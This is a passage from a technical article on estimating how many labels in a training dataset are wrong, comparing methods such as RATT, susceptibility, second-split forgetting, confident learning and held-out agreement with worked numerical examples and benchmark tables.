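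Networks also tend to learn images from rare subgroups later. Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, merged the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 groups of five. Within each group they kept 500 images of one original class, 250 of the next, then 125, 64 and 32. They varied which classes were rare across 20 runs to average out differences in difficulty between classes. The smaller the subgroup, the later the network learned its images.

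Real datasets often have many such subgroups. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviews a theory by Feldman in which each class is a mixture of a few common subgroups and a "long tail" of rare ones. If a dataset has a single photograph of a rare skin condition, the other photographs don't help the network classify it, so the network has to memorize the label. This is useful because a patient with the same condition may appear later. Li, Luo and colleagues criticize current research for confusing these valid but atypical examples with erroneous ones. This confusion can cause a large error in an estimate of *r*. If 10% of a perfectly labelled source consists of examples that a network can only memorize, *a* stays near 0.9 during the early-learning phase, and the source appears to have a noise rate of 10%.

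Networks eventually fit such examples. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports up to 100% accuracy on the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images when they are in the training set, and attributes this to memorization. A late rise in *A* can therefore come from correct labels as well as wrong ones.

The loss history of an individual example is ambiguous for the same reason. *Towards Memorization Estimation* (Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues, 2025) adds up each example's loss over all of training. The loss on an easy ImageNet photograph of a peacock was high only briefly, while the loss on a hard one stayed high for much longer, although both show peacocks. The total closely resembles Feldman and Zhang's leave-one-out memorization score and takes about a ten-thousandth of the computation. The paper also uses it to find mislabelled examples, but a high total alone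 doesn't distinguish a mislabelled example from an unusual one with the correct label.

### Checking a sample by hand

Verifying the labels of a small random sample from the same source is enough to estimate *a*. Suppose a dermatologist checks 200 photographs from a large source with *A* = 0.72 and finds 160 correct labels, and the network's predictions match 144 of those 160. Then *a* is about 144/160 = 0.9, and if *M* is zero, *r* = 1 − *A*/*a* = 0.2.

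The dermatologist could have got 0.2 without the network, since 40 of the 200 labels were wrong. That direct count has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. Using *A* and *a* reduces it to 2.1, the same as a direct count of about 360 photographs would give.

Choosing which photographs to check helps much more. While *M* is zero, every label that the network matches is correct, so all the wrong labels are among the 28% that it doesn't match. If the dermatologist checks 200 of these mismatches and finds that a fraction *w* are wrong, the estimate is

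$$r = (1-A)\,w$$

With *w* = 0.714 this is again 0.2, but the standard error is 0.9 points. A direct count would require about 2,000 checks for the same precision.

Some of the matches are worth checking too, because this would reveal wrong labels that the network memorized and regular errors that it learned early, neither of which appears among the mismatches. If 100 randomly chosen matches are all correct, probably no more than 3% of all matches are wrong, which could add about two points to *r*.

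The sample has to come from the same source as the dataset. Textbook photographs are clearer than those from a busy clinic, so using them would make *a* too high. *a* would also be too high if the dermatologist skipped the photographs that are hard to judge.

Held-out examples with unchecked labels are a poor substitute for examples with checked labels. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021) describes a classifier with an accuracy of 69.9% on correct labels and 45.9% on a validation set with 40% instance-dependent noise. Using the classifier's error rate on the validation set to estimate the noise rate would give 54%, which is too high. A worse classifier also scored higher on the unchecked labels.

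### Adding wrong labels on purpose

A cheaper idea is to add a known amount of noise and see how the curve responds. Suppose someone moves a random fraction *q* of the labels to a different class, chosen evenly from the other *K* − 1, and trains again. A few of these changes correct a wrong label by accident, so the new share of correct labels is (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*) + *rq*/(*K* − 1). If *a* is unchanged and *M* is zero in both runs, training accuracy is multiplied by

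$$\frac{A'}{A} = 1 - q + \frac{q\,r}{(K-1)(1-r)}$$

For ten classes and *q* = 0.2, the factor is 0.800 when *r* is 0 and 0.806 when *r* is 0.2. In the example with 1,000 photographs, these factors give 576 and 580 matches. This difference of four is smaller than the standard deviation of nearly six that comes from choosing at random which labels to change. The extra noise could also easily lower *a* from 0.900 to 0.894, which would cancel the difference.

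Even this small difference results from treating *M* as exactly zero. The changes are made without regard to which labels were correct, so if the network's predictions stay the same, the expected new accuracy is

$$A' = (1-q)\,A + \frac{q\,(1-A)}{K-1}$$

which doesn't contain *r* at all. It gives 0.582 for the skin photographs whether the original noise rate was zero or 20%. Only a change in how the network learns could reveal something about *r*.

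Researchers have used such changes to judge models. *Intervention Efficiency and Perturbation Validation Framework* (2025) describes one test, Mutation Validation, that flips some labels and measures how much performance drops. The reasoning is that a good model should fit the flipped labels poorly, so its training accuracy should fall a lot. Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization*, tried an earlier version of this test on a dataset that was already noisy. They took CIFAR-10 with half its labels redrawn at random, which makes about 45% of all labels wrong, and randomized another 25%. Across ten network designs, a larger drop correlated weakly with more memorization of the original noise, when it should have correlated with less.

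### RATT

Added random labels are more useful for measuring *M*, because their owner knows how they arose and can track the network's accuracy on them separately. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2021), in *RATT*, turned this into a method for limiting a classifier's error on new examples. The name stands for "Randomly Assign, Train and Track", and the method has four steps:

1. Take *n* correctly labelled examples and a smaller number *m* of new, unlabelled ones.
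2. Give each unlabelled example a label chosen at random from all the classes.
3. Train a network on both groups together in the usual way.
4. Measure the error *e*<sub>c</sub> on the correctly labelled group and the error *e*<sub>r</sub> on the randomly labelled group.

With two classes, about half of the random labels are correct by chance. Those examples are otherwise like the correctly labelled group, so the network's error on them should be about *e*<sub>c</sub>. Since *e*<sub>r</sub> is the average of the errors on the two halves, the error on the wrong half must be about 2*e*<sub>r</sub> − *e*<sub>c</sub>. The memorized fraction of the added wrong labels is one minus this:

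$$M_{\text{added}} \approx e_c + 1 - 2e_r$$

This works without anyone knowing which of the random labels are wrong.

The next step connects memorization to new examples. A network that has trained on a wrong label should predict that label at least as often as it would for a similar example it has never seen. With two classes, predicting the wrong label for a new example is simply a mistake. The error on new examples is therefore at most *M*<sub>added</sub>, plus an allowance for sampling error. Garg and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

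$$e_{\text{new}} \le e_c + 1 - 2e_r + \left(\sqrt{2}\,e_r + 2 + \frac{m}{2n}\right)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{m}}$$

Suppose a network has an error of 0.05 on 50,000 correct labels and 0.46 on 10,000 random ones. The main part of the bound is 0.05 + 1 − 0.92 = 0.13. Allowing for sampling error with δ = 0.1 adds 0.05, so the error on new examples is at most about 0.18. If the network trains until it fits every label, both measured errors are zero and the bound is at least 1, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. RATT gives a good bound only because networks usually fit correct labels first.

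The theorem covers procedures that directly minimize the number of training errors, and Garg and colleagues prove a similar result for linear models trained by gradient descent. For deep networks, they have to assume that fitting a wrong label in training is at least as common as predicting it for a new example. The assumption seems mild, and none of their experiments violated the bound. BERT, a language model they trained to classify film reviews, had a predicted accuracy of at least 79.8% and an actual accuracy of 88.0%.

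The bound is weaker with more classes. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, the guaranteed accuracy was only 45.7%, while the actual accuracy was 88.9%. The main part of the bound gave 76.4%, from which the sampling allowance subtracted 30.7 points.

Someone with a doubtful source doesn't have the correctly labelled group that the bound requires, but can still add random labels to estimate *M*. Let *A*<sub>added</sub> be the network's accuracy on them. One in *K* is correct by chance, so

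$$A_{\text{added}} \approx \frac{a}{K} + \frac{(K-1)\,M}{K}$$

With ten classes and *A*<sub>added</sub> = 0.12, *M* is 0.033 if *a* is 0.9 and 0.044 if *a* is 0.8, a difference of about one percentage point. The noise rate depends much more on *a*. If *A* is 0.72, the noise rate is 21% when *a* is 0.9 and 11% when *a* is 0.8, so *a* still has to be estimated from checked labels. The calculation also assumes that the network fits the source's own errors as quickly as random ones. If the source's errors follow a pattern, the true *M* is higher.

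A more recent method leaves the training labels as they are. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) adds to the network an extra output that predicts random labels, and can penalize the network when this output predicts them correctly. On ImageNet with 10% label noise, a stronger penalty reduced training accuracy on the wrongly labelled images, while accuracy on the correctly labelled ones remained high. The extra output's accuracy was closely linked to the fit on wrong labels, so it could serve as a signal that *M* is rising.

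### Susceptibility

Forouzesh and colleagues track memorization with a single batch of randomly labelled examples that the main network never trains on. They started by observing that networks differ greatly in how fast they fit a wrong label. They trained two networks of the same design on one CIFAR-10 image of a deer labelled "cat". The network previously trained on correct labels took 99 steps to predict "cat", while the one previously trained on half-randomized labels took two.

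Their measure, susceptibility, requires only one step at a time. After each epoch *τ*, they calculate the loss on the random batch, make a copy of the network, train the copy on the batch for one step and calculate the loss again. Susceptibility after *t* epochs is the average drop so far:

$$\zeta(t) = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\left[\ell_{\text{before}}(\tau) - \ell_{\text{after}}(\tau)\right]$$

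They then discard the copy, so the measurement doesn't affect training. A large drop means a single step makes the network noticeably better at fitting random labels.

Across many networks trained on the half-randomized CIFAR-10, susceptibility had a correlation of 0.884 with *M*, the accuracy on the wrongly labelled subset. Training accuracy, *A*, was far less informative. In one comparison of a small network trained with different methods, a sudden jump in *A* came from the correctly labelled subset in one run and from the wrongly labelled subset in another, so the jump alone was not enough to tell whether the network was still learning the true classes or had started memorizing. In that comparison, the correlation between susceptibility and *M* was weaker, at 0.636.

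Training accuracy predicts test accuracy better when combined with susceptibility. The correlation between training and test accuracy was 0.608 across all the networks, and it rose to 0.951 after Forouzesh and colleagues removed the half with the highest susceptibility. When few wrong labels are memorized, a higher *A* mostly reflects a higher *a*. The method also selected better networks on Clothing-1M, a set of a million clothing pictures with labels taken from the accompanying text. Networks with above-average training accuracy had a mean test accuracy of 61.8% if their susceptibility was below average and 57.9% if it was above.

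Susceptibility can show when *M* starts to rise, and so when *A* is no longer reliable for estimating *r*. But it measures a drop in loss, and the size of that drop doesn't translate directly into a value of *M*. It also gives no information about *a*. A network that always gives the same answer has low susceptibility even though it has learned nothing, which is why Forouzesh and colleagues also need training accuracy.

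In their theory, a very wide network with one hidden layer fits new random labels faster if its original training data had more label noise. In principle, one could therefore also use susceptibility to compare the noise rates of two sources, but their experiments compare networks trained on the same dataset.

### Telling hard examples from mislabelled ones

*a* would matter less if we could distinguish individual wrong labels from hard correct ones. Maini and colleagues' method, second-split forgetting, measures how quickly a network forgets a label. They divide a dataset into two halves and train a network on the first until it fits every label. They then continue training on the second half only and, for each example in the first half, record the epoch after which the network never again predicts the observed label.

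When a cat is mislabelled "dog", the second half still contains many correctly labelled images of similar cats. Training on them pushes the network's prediction back to "cat", so it forgets the wrong label within a few epochs. For an image of a rare breed, the second half contains few similar images that could contradict its label, so the network forgets it slowly. The network usually doesn't forget images that are hard but common, since the second half contains more of the same kind. Maini and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers, assuming that the second half has no mislabelled or rare examples.

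The method was tested on several datasets in which 10% of the labels were wrong. The table gives the AUC, which is the probability that a measure ranks a randomly chosen wrong label as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Measure | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Times forgotten during first training | 0.580 | 0.300 |
| Epoch when learned | 0.740 | 0.700 |
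| Number of epochs predicted correctly | 0.900 | 0.899 |
| Total confidence in the label | 0.947 | 0.860 |
| Second-split forgetting time | 0.938 | 0.865 |
| Learning and forgetting times combined | 0.958 | 0.926 |

In their summary of the CIFAR-10 results, Maini and colleagues give 0.94 for their method, forgetting time, and 0.58 to 0.90 for measures from the first training run. That range leaves out total confidence, which did slightly better than forgetting time. On CIFAR-100, counting the epochs with a correct prediction also did better than forgetting time.

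The main advantage of forgetting time over learning time is that it is less likely to mistake correct labels in small subgroups for wrong ones. Forgetting time had little relation to subgroup size, whereas learning time depended on it strongly. When Maini and colleagues removed the examples that a network learned last, test accuracy fell more than when they removed random examples, so many of the late-learned examples were valuable. Removing the quickly forgotten examples lowered test accuracy less than random removal on clean data, and improved it on noisy data.

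The method also found real errors in SST-2, a collection of film reviews. The paper lists ten quickly forgotten sentences, and all of them have the wrong label, including "Lacks depth", which is labelled positive. But the second training run needs a suitable learning rate. If the rate is very low, the network can learn the second half without forgetting anything, and if it is very high, the network may forget everything.

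### Comparing with known examples

Siddiqui and colleagues' method, MAP-D, adds reference examples to the training set in small groups with known properties, called probe suites. On ImageNet, these included typical photographs, atypical ones, photographs with added pixel noise, photographs with random labels, and random pixels with random labels, with 250 examples in each group. For each training example, MAP-D records the loss at every epoch and finds the 20 reference examples with the most similar loss curves. If 15 of those have random labels, MAP-D assigns the example a 75% probability of belonging to that category.

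On ImageNet, the network learned typical photographs fastest and those with random labels slowest, and this order was stable throughout training. MAP-D's random-label category included plainly mislabelled photographs, but also artistic images and scenes with several objects, for which more than one label could be right. Building the probe suites requires no new human labels, but choosing the typical and atypical examples relies on existing scores of how predictable each example is from the others, which a new dataset might not have.

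Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with medical images in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*. They first looked at entropy, which measures how uncertain a prediction is. The entropy curves were almost identical for a difficult but correctly labelled photograph of a mole and for a mole mislabelled as melanoma. But predictions for difficult, correctly labelled images differed from the labels at first and matched them later, while predictions for mislabelled images mostly continued to differ from the labels.

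They therefore count entropy as positive when the prediction matches the observed label and negative when it doesn't, then add up the values over all epochs. A prediction split 60% to 40% between two classes counts as +0.67 or −0.67, but one that is 99% sure the label is wrong counts as only −0.06. The score therefore works best if wrong labels keep the network uncertain, as they did in these datasets.

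Li, Zheng and colleagues set a threshold by moving a random 1/(*K* + 1) of the examples to an invented extra class and taking the average score of those examples. On 10,015 skin images with symmetric noise, the method's F1 score, which combines the share of wrong labels found with the share of flagged labels that are wrong, was 84% at a noise rate of 50%. At a noise rate of 10% it was only 50%, though still the best of the 11 methods compared. When few labels are wrong, correct labels make up much of what a method flags, even if it misjudges only a small proportion of them.

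Gradients may provide a clearer separation. In *Fisher Rank Inflation*, Bathula and Joshi (2026) calculate the gradient of each example's loss with respect to the network's last layer, and measure how many different directions these gradients vary in. Their measure, the effective rank, is 10 if the variation is spread evenly over ten directions. It rises while the network memorizes wrong labels, because each wrong label produces a gradient in its own direction, and falls once the network has fitted them.

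They tested whether the measure merely reflects difficulty, using CIFAR-10 with half the labels wrong. At the peak, they removed examples one at a time and recorded how much the effective rank fell. The median fall was 0.0707 for memorized wrong labels, and 0.00006 for both ordinary correct labels and the correct labels with the highest loss. So hard correct examples behaved like easy ones, at least in the median. On human labels for CIFAR-10, about 94 of the 100 examples with the largest effect had wrong labels.

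The height of the peak might also be used to measure *r*. It rose with each increase in noise, from 28.9 with no added noise to 97.1 with 60% wrong labels. But the comparison of hard and easy examples was within a single dataset. A clean source with many classes or rare subgroups might have a higher peak than one without them, so the heights would need calibration.

The methods differ a good deal in what they require beyond an ordinary training run.

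| Method | Additional requirements |
|---|---|
| RATT | A correctly labelled group and new examples with random labels |
| Susceptibility | One randomly labelled batch, and one extra training step per epoch |
| Second-split forgetting | A second half of the data with mostly correct labels, and a second training run |
| MAP-D | Probe suites, and the loss of every example at every epoch |
| Cumulative loss | The loss of every example throughout training |
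| Signed entropy | Predictions at every epoch, and an invented class |
| Effective rank | Last-layer gradients for a few thousand examples, and training past the start of memorization |

Baygorrea and Gomes tested a stopping rule that uses no labels when it runs, but they chose the rule using clean validation labels.

### From suspicious examples to a noise rate

Most of these methods rank examples, and a ranking doesn't show how many labels are wrong. With a threshold, a method flags a fraction *F* of the dataset. If it flags a fraction *d* of the wrong labels and a fraction *f* of the correct ones, then *F* = *rd* + (1 − *r*)*f*, and therefore

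$$r = \frac{F - f}{d - f}$$

Reference examples with random labels provide an estimate of *d*, the share of mislabeled examples that the method flags, as long as the source's own errors are equally random. Suppose *d* is 0.9 and the method flags 22% of a source. If *f*, the share of correctly labeled examples that the method flags, is 0.05, the noise rate is 20%. If the source has more unusual examples and *f* is 0.10, the noise rate is 15%.

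Training accuracy fits the same formula. If we flag every example whose predicted label differs from its observed label, then *F* = 1 − *A*, *d* = 1 − *M* and *f* = 1 − *a*. A better detector reduces *f*, and therefore the error that difficulty can cause, but *f* still depends on the source, so measuring it requires some checked labels from that source.

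## Other ways to estimate a dataset's noise rate

Training accuracy gives a usable estimate of *r* only before memorization starts. After memorization is complete, *r* can also be estimated, but only from examples that the network hasn't trained on.

### Agreement on held-out labels

In *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2019) randomly split a dataset into two halves, train a network on one half, and count how often its predictions match the observed labels in the other. They call this noisy cross-validation.

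The estimate depends on a claim about networks that train to convergence. Suppose 60% of the cats in the training half have the label "cat" and 40% have the label "dog". According to the claim, the network then predicts "cat" for 60% of the cats it hasn't seen and "dog" for the other 40%. In general, it predicts class *j* for an unseen example of class *i* with probability *T<sub>ij</sub>*, so its predictions have the same error pattern as the labels. If the prediction and the observed label err independently, they agree with probability

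$$P(\text{agreement} \mid \text{true class } i) = \sum_{j} T_{ij}^2$$

For symmetric and pair-flip noise this becomes

$$g_{\text{symmetric}} = (1-r)^2 + \frac{r^2}{K-1}, \qquad g_{\text{pair-flip}} = (1-r)^2 + r^2$$

The first term covers cases where the prediction and the label are both correct, and the second covers cases where both name the same wrong class. With ten classes and 40% symmetric noise, the agreement is 0.38. An accurate network that stopped training early would agree with about 0.60 of the held-out labels, because it predicts the true class and 60% of the labels are correct. Putting 0.60 into the symmetric formula gives a noise rate of 0.23. The table repeats the calculation for other rates.

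| True *r* | Agreement after full memorization | Agreement of an accurate early-stopped network | *r* from the formula if training stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Toner and Storkey derived held-out accuracy as a linear function of *q*, the fraction of held-out examples whose true class the network predicts. Both columns of agreement are points on that line. The early-stopped network has *q* = 1, and the claim of Chen and colleagues amounts to *q* = 1 − *r*. If *q* is between these values, the noise rate is between the two estimates, so an agreement of 0.60 means that *r* is between 0.23 and 0.40. On a difficult task, *q* can be lower than 1 − *r*, and both estimates are then too high.

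Good evidence supports the claim when training is long. Chen and colleagues trained a ResNet-110 for 200 epochs on half of CIFAR-10, and the agreement followed the formulas closely for both types of noise, though it was sometimes slightly lower. In *Confident Learning*, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) trained a ResNet-50 for 350 epochs on noisy versions of CIFAR-10. Its accuracy on verified test labels was 78.4%, 60.2% and 27.0% at noise rates of 20%, 40% and 70%, close to the predicted 80%, 60% and 30%. But the ResNet-34 that Wei and colleagues trained on human labels with *r* = 0.40 reached 77.7%, far above the predicted 60%. Using the formula therefore requires knowing whether the network has memorized its labels, which is hard to establish without verified labels.

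High training accuracy isn't a reliable sign of clean labels. Chen and colleagues used data augmentation, which randomly shifts and mirrors the images and makes wrong labels harder to fit. At symmetric noise rates of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, final training accuracy was 0.58, 0.40, 0.24 and 0.36. Estimating *r* as 1 − *A* would give too low a value every time and would rank the dataset with no correct labels as cleaner than the one with 10% correct labels. The network's agreement with held-out labels still matched the formula.

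The formula is also ambiguous at such rates. The symmetric curve reaches its minimum at *r* = 0.9 for ten classes and then rises again, so noise rates of 0.8 and 1.0 both give an agreement of 0.11. With pair-flip noise, the ambiguity extends over the whole range. At *r* = 0.4, the prediction and the label are both correct 36% of the time and share the same wrong class 16% of the time. At *r* = 0.6 these figures swap, so the agreement is 0.52 in both cases. The formula adds the squares of *r* and 1 − *r*, so it gives the same result for either rate. Choosing between them requires outside knowledge, such as an assurance that most labels are correct.

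Chen and colleagues also use the estimate to set how many high-loss examples to discard when selecting correctly labelled ones. For speed, they train a smaller network for only 50 epochs, which leaves less time to memorize. They always use the symmetric formula, even with 40% asymmetric noise (the same as pair-flip noise in their definition). A network that had fully memorized this noise would have an agreement of 0.52, and the symmetric formula would give *r* = 0.29. Less memorization would lower the estimate further. The selection works well. With 50% symmetric noise, four rounds kept about 90% of the correct labels, and only about 10% of the selected labels were wrong. Good selection therefore doesn't require an accurate estimate of *r*, so its success is weak evidence that the estimate is accurate.

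### Disagreement between two networks

Two networks can memorize the same wrong labels in different orders. In *Double Descent of Discrepancy*, Luo and Dong (2023) trained pairs of networks with the same design, data and batch order but different random starting weights. They tracked the discrepancy *D*, which for classification is the fraction of training examples on which the two networks predict different classes. Calculating *D* doesn't require labels, although training the networks does.

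With noisy labels, *D* fell at first, then rose, then fell towards zero as both networks fitted the whole training set. This happened with several network designs on CIFAR-10 and Mini-ImageNet, and the rise was more pronounced with more noise. Luo and Dong then trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with between 10% and 100% of the labels corrupted, and found that the height of the peak rose almost linearly with the corruption level (*R*² = 0.99).

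A rough calculation shows why a straight line is plausible. Suppose both networks predict the true class for every correctly labelled example, each has independently memorized a fraction *M* of the wrong labels, and both predict the true class for the rest. They then disagree on an example only if exactly one of them has memorized its wrong label, so

$$D = 2r\,M(1-M)$$

This peaks at *r*/2 when *M* is one half. In practice, the peak could be lower because both networks tend to memorize the same easy errors first. It could also be higher because fitting wrong labels disturbs predictions on other examples. Luo and Dong suggest a similar explanation, in which the networks start by fitting nearly unrelated parts of the noise, but they haven't proved it.

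Since theory doesn't supply the slope, anyone using the method has to calibrate it by corrupting a clean dataset at several known rates, training two networks at each rate, and fitting a line to the peaks. They can then use the line to convert a new dataset's peak into a noise rate. Luo and Dong warn that a different dataset size or distribution of examples may change the line. They expect accurate estimates only for very similar datasets, such as new data from the same distribution. A hospital could perhaps calibrate on its own verified scans from the previous year, but a line fitted to CIFAR-10 would be no use for X-rays.

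The estimate is also less precise than an *R*² of 0.99 might suggest. Over ten evenly spaced corruption levels, that value means the points scatter around the line by the equivalent of two to three percentage points of noise, even on the calibration dataset. Luo and Dong's corruption level also has to be converted to *r*, because some redrawn labels are still correct. The method misses regular errors for the same reason training accuracy does. If both networks learn early to label dark dogs as "cats", they agree on those images.

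### Mixture models of the loss

Early in training, wrong labels usually have a higher loss than correct ones, so a histogram of the losses often has two humps. A mixture model describes the histogram as a weighted sum of two distributions:

$$p(\ell) = (1-\pi)\,f_{\text{low}}(\ell) + \pi\,f_{\text{high}}(\ell)$$

If the high-loss hump consists of the wrong labels, its weight π is an estimate of *r*. The usual fitting procedure starts with a guess for the centre, width and weight of both humps. It calculates the probability that each example belongs to the high-loss hump, uses those probabilities to update the guess, and repeats both steps until the values stop changing.

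For example, suppose the fit to the 1,000 photographs gives a low hump centred at 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.4, a high hump centred at 2.5 with a standard deviation of 0.6, and π = 0.2. A photograph with a loss of 0.5 almost certainly belongs to the low hump. One with a loss of 1.4 has a 28% probability of belonging to the high hump, so it counts as 0.28 of a wrong label. Adding these probabilities over all the photographs gives an estimate of 200 wrong labels.

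*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) describes two training methods that use mixture models. DivideMix fits a mixture of normal distributions to the cross-entropy losses after each epoch to decide how many examples to treat as correctly labelled. Wrong Event counts the epochs in which the prediction for each example differed from its observed label, then fits those counts with a mixture of beta distributions, which suit values with fixed limits.

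A mixture model requires no verified labels and no assumption about which wrong classes mislabeled examples are assigned to. But it splits the losses into two groups even if every label is correct, and it then counts hard examples as mislabeled. It also has to be fit before memorization lowers the loss on wrong labels so much that the two groups merge.

### Confident learning

Confident learning, the method of Northcutt and colleagues, estimates a full table of how often each true class has each observed label. The noise rate is the sum of the entries for which the two differ. The procedure has four steps:

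1. Use cross-validation to get class probabilities for each example from a network that didn't train on it. Northcutt and colleagues divide the data into four parts.
2. For each class, calculate a threshold, which is the average probability that the network gives to the class on examples with that observed label.
3. Find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold for an example, and count the example under the one with the highest probability. Leave out examples that reach no threshold.
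4. Scale the counts so that each observed label has the share it has in the dataset.

The threshold for class *j*, where *n<sub>j</sub>* examples have the observed label *j*, is

$$t_j = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i:\,y_i = j} \hat{p}_j(x_i)$$

Northcutt and colleagues illustrate step 3 with these counts:

| Observed label | Counted as dog | Counted as fox | Counted as cow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 100 | 40 | 20 |
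| Fox | 56 | 60 | 0 |
| Cow | 32 | 12 | 80 |

Of the 400 examples, 160 are off the diagonal, so the estimated noise rate is 0.40. Scaling doesn't change it in this case.

Separate thresholds compensate for a network that is more confident about some classes than others, and they allow the method to work with probabilities that reflect the noise. Suppose *r* is 0.4 with pair-flip noise, and the network gives every unseen cat a probability of 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog". Among images labelled "cat", the network gives that label a probability of 0.6 for the 60% that are cats and 0.4 for the 40% that belong to another class. The threshold is therefore 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, which is the agreement rate from the pair-flip formula. Every cat reaches the threshold for "cat" and none reaches the threshold for "dog", so the method correctly counts the 40% of cats labelled "dog" as errors.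 At *r* = 0.6 the threshold is again 0.52, but every cat reaches only the threshold for "dog", so the estimate is 0.4 instead of 0.6.

Northcutt and colleagues prove that the counts are exact under three conditions. Examples of a class must be more likely than examples of any other class to get that class's label. No example may reach the thresholds of two classes, and no error in the network's probabilities may move an example across a threshold. They also assume that labelling errors depend only on the true class, which rules out the instance-dependent errors people make.

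On CIFAR-10, the table's individual entries were accurate, but the noise rate they gave was not. At noise rates of 20% and 40%, the typical error of an entry was 0.004. In one example with 40% noise, more than 80% of the 100 entries were within 0.005 of the true value, yet the off-diagonal entries added up to 0.487 instead of 0.40. All ten diagonal entries were too low. Correctly labelled aeroplanes, for example, make up 4.0% of the dataset but only 1.3% of the estimate. An average over entries doesn't show how small errors in the same direction add up.

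The method's reported precision and recall also show how many labels it flags. The table compares the result with that of flagging every example whose held-out prediction differs from its label.

| True *r* | Flagged by confident learning | Flagged by held-out disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 26% | 35% |
| 0.40 | 47% | 52% |

The thresholds help, but both counts are still too high. Held-out disagreement is one minus the agreement that Chen and colleagues use. Their formula for symmetric noise converts the last column to noise rates of 0.20 and 0.32. The first rate is correct, but the second is too low, possibly because the noise in this experiment was uneven across classes.

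### When few labels are wrong

Noise rates of 20% or 40% are much higher than those of most carefully made datasets. *AQuA* (Goswami, Sanil and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate by Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller that label errors average at least 3.3% across the test sets of ten popular image, text and audio benchmarks.

Held-out agreement can't measure a rate this low unless the network is almost perfect. A ResNet-34 trained on correct labels predicts the true class for about 93% of held-out CIFAR-10 images. With 3.3% symmetric noise, a network that accurate would agree with 90% of the held-out labels. Simple disagreement would then give an estimate of 10%, and the formula for a network that has memorized its labels would give 5.2%. On a perfectly labelled dataset, the two estimates would be 7% and 3.6%, both above the 3.3% to be measured. The discrepancy between two networks is no better,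 because it scatters by two to three percentage points, nearly as much as the rate itself.

Using a detector can work if people check the labels it flags and remove the false alarms. Suppose 33 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and a detector flags 90% of the wrong labels and 2% of the correct ones. It flags about 30 wrong labels and 19 correct ones, so counting flags alone would give a noise rate of 4.9%. Checking all 49 lowers the estimate to 3.0%. This is a lower limit, because nobody has looked at the errors that the detector missed. Goswami and colleagues point out that such checks measure precision but not recall, which is why an estimate of this kind is stated as "at least" 3.3%.

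False alarms are common in practice. People who checked 500 of the ImageNet training labels that confident learning had flagged found a problem with 58%. These problems included photographs of several objects and overlapping classes as well as plain errors. For example, ImageNet has two classes called "maillot", and confident learning counted 645 images labelled "projectile" as missiles, which are projectiles. Whether those labels are wrong depends on how an error is defined, and at a noise rate of a few percent the definition can change *r* considerably.

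### What the detection benchmarks measure

Comparing these estimators would require many datasets with known noise rates and a record of how far off each estimate was. The two largest benchmarks in this area, by Pickler and colleagues and by Goswami and colleagues, instead test how well methods find individual label errors.

Pickler and colleagues tell each method how many labels are wrong. The method ranks the examples by how suspect their labels are and flags that many, so it flags one correct label for every wrong one it misses. Its score is the share of wrong labels it misses. Someone with an unfamiliar dataset would first have to estimate *r* to know how many labels to flag.

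The table gives the percentage of wrong labels missed in six of the 17 settings. Food-101N contains food photographs, and its label errors, like those in Clothing1M, are real.

| Ranking method | CIFAR-10, symmetric, 20% | CIFAR-10, pair-flip, 20% | CIFAR-10, human, 9% | CIFAR-10, human, 40% | Clothing1M, 38% | Food-101N, 19% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at the last epoch | 9.0 | 13.3 | 33.9 | 15.8 | 32.3 | 43.8 |
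| Share of epochs with a mismatch | 7.6 | 5.6 | 23.8 | 12.8 | 29.6 | 33.4 |
| Margin of average probabilities | 7.2 | 6.1 | 23.4 | 12.6 | 28.4 | 35.1 |
| Held-out disagreement | 9.3 | 33.1 | 29.5 | 16.9 | 33.1 | 44.5 |
| Confident learning, held-out | 23.8 | 23.1 | 52.5 | 27.8 | 41.6 | 66.3 |

The margin method averages an example's class probabilities over all epochs, then compares the observed label with the most probable other class. Pickler and colleagues recommend it as the most reliable method overall. Scoring each example by the fraction of epochs in which the prediction differs from the observed label works almost as well. The average of this score over a dataset equals the average of 1 − *A* over all epochs, so the training accuracy curve combines per-example records that locate errors fairly well. But even the best methods missed 23% of the human errors at a noise rate of 9%.

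Confident learning does badly partly because the benchmark fixes the number of flags. The method sorts examples into suspicious and unsuspicious groups, and the fixed number may be larger or smaller than the suspicious group. Pickler and colleagues therefore also compared the methods with the number of flags set to the size of that group. In that comparison, on CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric noise, confident learning missed 24.5% of the wrong labels and the margin method missed 14.1%.

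Pickler and colleagues also compared predictions recorded during ordinary training with held-out ones. The held-out predictions were worse at finding label errors in most settings, even though a network can't memorize labels it hasn't seen. With 20% pair-flip noise on CIFAR-10, ranking by the last epoch's margin missed 11.7% of errors with ordinary predictions and 29.1% with held-out ones. They suggest this is because cross-validation leaves each network with less training data, and because scores from different networks may not be comparable. Held-out predictions did help single-epoch methods on three tabular datasets where the networks had memorized many wrong labels.

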